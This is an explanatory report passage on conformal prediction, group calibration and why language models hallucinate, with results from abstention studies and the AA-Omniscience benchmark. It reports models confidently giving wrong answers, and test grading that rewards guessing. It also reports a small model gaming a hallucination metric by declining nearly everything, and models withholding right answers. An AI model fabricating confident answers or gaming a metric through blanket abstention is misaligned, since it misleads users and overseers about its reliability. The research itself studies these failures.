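Unequal answer rates can also be a burden. At the 88% threshold, the software would pass 62% of B's cases to a person but only 30% of A's. B could face longer waits, or get better decisions if the person is more accurate than the software. Jones and colleagues did not measure these effects.

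### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one, a frequency called coverage. The method needs no assumptions about the model and few about the data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

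A simple version with 90% coverage works as follows.

1. The developer trains a model and sets aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each of those cases, the software calculates a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. It sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
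4. For a new case, it calculates the misfit score of every possible answer and puts all the answers at or below the threshold into the set.

With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a patient a 92% probability of pneumonia, the set contains only that diagnosis. If it gives four diagnoses probabilities of 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%, the set contains the first three.

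If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its true answer is equally likely to fall in any position when all 100 scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true answer.

This holds for any model, but a poor model needs larger sets. In Rafe and Das's survey, sets from the tree-based model contained an average of 3.24 of the five possible answers. A baseline that used no information about the person also had coverage of about 90%, with an average of 3.74 answers. The proof doesn't apply to novel inputs, such as a patient from a different hospital, who may not come from the same population as the calibration cases.

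The guarantee is also an average over that population. Coverage of 93% for a nine-tenths majority and 63% for everyone else meets a 90% guarantee exactly, since 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%. Coverage can differ this much because the method sets a single threshold from everyone's scores, most of which come from the majority. If the model fits the minority badly, many of the minority's true answers will have scores above that threshold.

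In the survey, average coverage ranged from 86.7% for Black people with a college degree to 92.3% for people of Asian or other ethnicity with some college education. Rafe and Das emphasise a larger figure, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups within each random division of the data, which averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 divisions. Much of that gap probably comes from small samples. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, a method with exactly 90% coverage in every group would still show a gap of about 11 points.

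### Why there is no useful guarantee for every input

A patient would rather have a guarantee for people exactly like them than one for the whole population. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that such exact guarantees are impossible without assumptions about the population. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) explains more precisely that when inputs include a continuous measurement, a method can offer such a guarantee only by giving trivial prediction sets.

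The reason is that a sample can't rule out a small enough exception. Consider a patient with a blood pressure of exactly 131.2746, and two populations that are identical except within a tiny range around that value. In the first population, nearly all patients in the range have disease X, and in the second they all have disease Y. If the range contains one person in a million, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 99.9% of the time. The method then has the same data for both populations. To guarantee 90% coverage for this patient in the second population, it has to include Y about 90% of the time, even if the first population is the real one. The same argument applies to every other disease.

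A method can achieve exactly 90% coverage for every kind of patient by listing every possible disease for nine patients in ten, chosen at random, and none for the rest, but a doctor learns nothing from these lists. A useful method must either assume something, such as that patients with similar blood pressure have similar risks, or give up the guarantee for each exact input. Barber and colleagues explore guarantees that are stronger than an average over everyone but weaker than a guarantee for each individual.

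### Guarantees for groups

The most direct compromise is to calibrate each group separately, so that each has its own threshold and its own guarantee of at least 90% coverage. This requires knowing the group of every calibration case and every new case.

It also needs enough calibration cases. With fewer than nine in a group, the position in step 3 is higher than the number of scores, so the set has to include every possible answer. With 32, the size of the smallest group in Rafe and Das's survey, the threshold is the 30th lowest score and the guaranteed coverage is 30/33, or 91%. But this is an average over all possible samples of 32. Coverage varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points for 32 cases and 1.6 points for 355, the size of the largest group.

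Rafe and Das compared using a separate threshold for each group with using one common threshold. They also tried a weighted average of the two, in which the group's own threshold has weight n/(n + 50), where n is the group's number of calibration cases. The table shows average coverage for five of the twelve groups.

| Group | Calibration cases | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
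| Black, college degree | 45 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Hispanic, college degree | 63 | 88.7% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| White, high school or less | 355 | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Asian or other, college degree | 32 | 92.1% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| Asian or other, some college | 43 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |

Rafe and Das conclude that separate thresholds made matters worse, because the average gap within each random division of the data rose from 13.5 to 14.7 points. The averages for each group look more favourable, as the lowest average coverage rose from 86.7% to 89.7% and the range across the twelve groups narrowed from 5.6 to 3.8 points. Separate thresholds seem to have corrected the typical shortfall but made coverage less predictable in any one division. They also enlarged the sets for Black people with a college degree by 0.44 answers on average. The blend had an average gap of 13.3 points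 and smaller increases in set size, but it has no formal guarantee.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and co-workers introduced in 2018, applies a similar idea to probabilities. It requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list at the same time, up to a small error:

|accuracy in group g at confidence q − q| ≤ ε, for every group g and every level of confidence q

In the earlier example with 80% confidence on every answer, a multicalibrated model could instead give about 82% on the larger group and 62% on the smaller one. The groups can overlap, so they might include women, people over 70 and women over 70. A developer can work towards multicalibration by repeatedly finding a group and a confidence level where the model's confidence differs from its accuracy, and correcting the probabilities there.

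Checking the result takes a lot of labelled data. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points takes around 250 cases. With ten levels of confidence, checking one group takes at least 2,500 cases, and if the group makes up 1% of the population, that requires a random sample of about 250,000. One case can count towards several overlapping groups, but the number of possible groups grows much faster than any data set. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million combinations, most of which would contain few people or none, so the developer has to decide which groups to put on the list.

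## Whether language models admit what they do not know

A classifier has to pick from a fixed list of answers, so other software has to turn its confidence into a warning. A language model can write the warning itself by answering "I don't know", but it often gives a wrong answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

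Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, they fit a model to a huge collection of text to produce a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model to be a useful assistant, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that score well. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads models to make false statements even when the training text contains no errors, and that the usual way of grading models discourages developers from removing them.

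### Generating true statements and recognising them

A base model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so it can also serve as a classifier of true and false statements. The classifier accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. Its test consists half of true statements drawn from the training text and half of false ones picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

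share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements with probabilities above 1/E and how often the training text contains those same statements.

The proof adds up two kinds of classification mistake. If a share f of the E false statements pass as true, each of those has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a share f of the model's output. If the classifier rejects a share g of the true statements, then low-probability statements make up a share g of the training text. When δ is zero, they also make up a share g of the model's output. At most V/E of the output can be low-probability true statements, because there are only V true statements and each of the low-probability ones has a probability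 of at most 1/E. Low-probability false statements therefore make up at least g − V/E of the output. The model's total error rate is at least f + g − V/E, and f + g is twice the misclassification rate, because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

For a birthday that the training text never mentions, the model can at best spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of 1/365, just below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and misclassifies half of the test. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random date is wrong.

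Pretraining tends to keep δ small because miscalibration raises the average loss. If a model generated its more likely statements too often overall, scaling down their probabilities would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

### The singleton bound

Kalai and colleagues apply the result to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. A model can memorise every answer in its training data, so its unavoidable errors are on facts missing from that data. The share of singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data, gives a rough measure of how much is missing (the Good-Turing estimate). If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not be on the singletons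 themselves, because the model can memorise those.

The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with N accounts for chance and is small only when the data set is large. With 20% singletons, 364 wrong dates per person and a perfectly calibrated model, the lower bound on the error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton share, so the bound for these facts cannot be made much stronger.

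The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each question has one correct answer, written one way, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail. But the theorem also assumes that the correct answers are random, and many real facts are partly predictable. A painter's name may suggest the country of her birth, for example, so a model can guess some unseen facts correctly and err less often than the bound.

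A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, which the bound permits because the model is badly calibrated. If 95% of the training examples state an answer and 5% say that the answer is unknown, the model says "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 5%, so δ is 0.95 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. False statements therefore result from fitting the training text and are not inherent to language models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also calls it a common misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, noting that models can abstain.

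Language models can hallucinate even when they aren't missing any facts. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" instead of single letters, which makes the letters harder to count.

### Why a guess scores better than a blank

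Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a graded scale that might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

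They propose that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, apparently by mistake.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right then earns 0.6 points on average, one with an 80% chance earns 0.2, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are equally good. Stating the threshold lets the same model do well at every setting, by answering more questions when mistakes are cheap and fewer when they are expensive.

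Kalai and colleagues support their account of grading with a proof about incentives and a review of tests, but they don't train models under different grading rules. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did so in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained three models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using two kinds of reward. One gave mistakes and abstentions the same score, and the other penalised mistakes. They then tested the models on quiz questions from TriviaQA and Google search questions from NQ-Open, with a penalty for mistakes.

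Models trained with the penalty scored higher in all six comparisons. For Qwen3-14B, the largest of the three models, the difference was 17 points per 100 questions on TriviaQA and 31 on NQ-Open. These scores use Kalai's rule multiplied by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The experiment is good evidence that the reward affects how readily a model guesses, but it doesn't show how much public tests influence what commercial developers reward.

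### Results on a test with penalties

AA-Omniscience is a large test that penalises wrong answers. Its developer is Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software engineering and other fields. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used the results of leading models to make sure the set was difficult. Models answer without search, under instructions to abstain unless they are confident. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention or partly right answer 0, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The test has two main measures besides accuracy:

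index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of 36 models, at 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The highest accuracy was 39%. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra had the highest index, at 44. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and an index of 43.

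Claude Fable 5.1 answered 24% of the questions wrongly, which is the difference between its two figures, 67 and 43. That is about 73% of the 33% of questions it didn't get right, though because the published scores are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 69% to 77%. The table gives similar calculations for three earlier models and a hypothetical model that always abstains.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Index | Hallucination rate |
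|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 49% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Claude Fable 5.1's index is 38 points higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's. About 31 of those points come from more right answers and only 7 from fewer wrong ones. Most of the improvement was therefore in knowledge, and when the newer model lacked the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one.

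This doesn't prove that Claude Fable 5.1 is worse at judging its own knowledge, because the two models missed different questions. Questions that a more knowledgeable model still misses may be those where a false answer looks especially plausible. Claude Fable 5.1's answers were also more reliable. Excluding partly right answers, 26% were wrong, compared with 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus and 58% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest hallucination rate of the four models.

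The lowest hallucination rate on the September leaderboard, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Abstentions increase the rate's denominator but never its numerator, so a model can reach a rate near zero by declining almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B must have abstained, or been partly right, on 99% of the questions it didn't get right. A model that knows very few of the answers can simply always abstain, whereas one that knows two-thirds of them has to work out which third it lacks. Jackson and colleagues note that even on the index, a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth in November 2025.

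### Calibration after post-training

Since the pretraining loss favours calibrated probabilities, a base model's confidence could be a useful guide to when it should abstain. Post-training can damage that calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. They attribute such changes to the different objective, since reinforcement learning rewards responses that score well rather than accurate probabilities. The measurements cover one model from 2023 choosing among four options, so they don't show how well current models are calibrated when they write free-form answers.

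Terven and colleagues measured the confidence of Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model. They asked the model whether its own proposed answer was correct and calculated its confidence by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False". In one test on TriviaQA, their software showed an answer only if this confidence exceeded a threshold of 65% or 85%. If the model had been calibrated, at most 35% of the answers shown at the 65% threshold would have been wrong, and at most 15% at the 85% threshold. Over both thresholds together, 36% were wrong.

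Rescaling and shifting the raw scores, using a correction fitted on 500 other questions, reduced the share of wrong answers to 23% but also cut the answer rate from 71% to 20%. The correction didn't change the ranking of the answers, so a randomly chosen right answer still scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time. The original confidence scores were therefore informative but too high overall. Terven and colleagues didn't test the base model, so their results can't show whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

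### Signals inside the model

A model may also contain information about whether it should answer that doesn't affect what it writes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such information in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed ordinary questions with unanswerable ones of three kinds: questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Just before the model wrote its first token, they calculated

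margin = highest raw score of a token that begins an answer − highest raw score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, where 50% would be chance. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% to 41% between models.

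To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues fitted an adjustable gate to each component of the network and observed which gates mattered to the margin. A median of 5% of the components largely determined it. Components that pushed towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

Strengthening the later components made the models decline more questions but did not make them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Amplifying these components by up to three times cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to 42%. A small separate network that read the components individually chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared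 with 69% for the sign of the margin, and wrongly declined only 13% of answerable questions. It also improved decisions on two sets of questions that it had not been trained on.

These results show that the models process information about unanswerable questions without always acting on it. The results are weaker evidence that models represent their own ignorance. The wording of a question about the far future may reveal that nobody can answer it, but the wording of a question about an obscure painter's birthplace doesn't show whether a particular model has learned it. Nguyen and colleagues say that their study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Terven and colleagues' measurements are more relevant to those, and show that Qwen3-14B could to some extent tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

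### Confidence on rare facts and in small languages

If these signals are weaker for rare facts or in small languages, models will give the least reliable warnings where they make the most mistakes. Kalai and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because δ is a single total over all questions, so overconfidence on rare facts can cancel out underconfidence on common ones. The same can happen when developers measure a classifier's calibration over a whole population.

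Tests with invented names provide some evidence, because a made-up name is an extreme case of a rare one. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 language models on 200 invented species names, with instructions that allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. On average, the models classified the invented species 34% of the time instead of answering "NA". This rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The full GPT-5 answered "NA" for 97.5% of the names, slightly less often than GPT-5 nano.

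Some models can therefore recognise a completely unfamiliar name almost every time. But a rare fact about a familiar subject may be harder to recognise as unknown. Adam Kalai's name appears on many research papers, but few documents are likely to give his birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different title that was plausible for his field but wrong. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found circuits for recognising familiar names and traced some hallucinations to misfires in them. If familiarity with a name makes a model more likely to answer, its confidence could be least reliable when the subject is well known and the particular fact is not, which the invented species don't test.

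NQ-Open offers another indirect comparison, because Qwen3-14B was less accurate on it than on TriviaQA. The model's score was also a weaker warning of wrong answers on NQ-Open, where it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 65% of the time, compared with 78% on TriviaQA. But the two sets differ in question style and in how completely they list acceptable answers, so rarity may not be the cause.

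A direct test would compare confidence with accuracy on facts grouped by how many training documents contain them, and on the same questions in different languages. Neither Terven and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues divide their main results this way, and Terven and colleagues used only English questions. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model admits what it doesn't know. A model that is right 80% of the time in English and 50% in Zulu could still warn its Zulu users properly if its confidence in Zulu also fell to 50%. If its confidence stayed at 80% in both languages, a rule that withheld answers below 75% confidence would withhold none, and half of the Zulu answers would be wrong.

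The strongest models' omissions on ElephantBench are also consistent with a failure to signal doubt, but an omission doesn't show how confident a model was in the answer it gave.

### Right answers withheld

Any method that makes a model abstain more will withhold some right answers along with the wrong ones. Terven and colleagues measured this effect when they trained a selector, a second copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of added parameters, to judge the original model's answers. They trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. The selector estimates the probability that a proposed answer to a question is right. The software shows the answer if that probability is above a threshold and responds "I don't know" otherwise.

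The table gives results per 100 new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The numbers of right and wrong answers follow from the published answer rates and error rates.

| Method | Answers given | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4 | 45.3 | 34.1 |
| Original confidence, uncorrected | 71.0 | 45.7 | 25.3 |
| Original confidence, corrected | 20.2 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
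| Trained selector | 30.9 | 26.4 | 4.5 |

Even when told the threshold, the model answered most questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. The selector and the two confidence methods judged the same proposed answers, so their results can be compared directly. Per 100 questions, the selector showed about 21 fewer wrong answers and 19 fewer right ones than uncorrected confidence. It showed 11 more right answers than corrected confidence and about the same number of wrong ones. Its advantage over corrected confidence was clearest at the 85% threshold, where corrected confidence answered only two of the 2,000 questions and the selector answered 21%.

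Losing 19 right answers to avoid 21 wrong ones is worthwhile only if mistakes do enough harm. Under Kalai's rule, a wrong answer loses as many points as 1.9 right answers earn at a threshold of 65%, and 5.7 at 85%, so the selector scored better than uncorrected confidence. On a test that counts only right answers, the same change would lower measured accuracy from 46% to 26%, which gives developers a reason not to make it.

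Training the answering model itself gave less certain results. Terven and colleagues tried four versions of reinforcement learning that penalized mistakes. The trained models answered 28% to 46% of the TriviaQA questions, and 22% to 31% of their answers were wrong. The differences between versions varied too much from one training run to another to show which worked best.

This training can fail to teach a model to abstain, because it rewards each response according to how much better it scored than the other responses sampled for the same question. With a threshold of t, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t. If all the sampled responses are answers, t lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't affect the comparison. The model can then learn which answers are better, but not that it should have abstained. It can learn that only if it sometimes abstains during training.

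The selector's judgement also carried over poorly to NQ-Open. It answered 9.5% of the questions, and 43% of its answers were marked wrong, so it scored slightly below a model that always abstains. Some of those answers were marked wrong only because the automatic marking required an exact match with a listed answer. A person who reviewed 150 responses from the two data sets with ChatGPT's help found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. These corrections raised the selector's score on NQ-Open close to zero, but not clearly above it.

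The average answer rate also does not show which questions go unanswered. If a selector gives lower probabilities to answers about rare facts, the system will say "I don't know" more often to questions about a local court than to questions about a capital city, including when the model had the right answer. A developer can check for this by counting the right answers withheld in each group, as well as the wrong answers shown.
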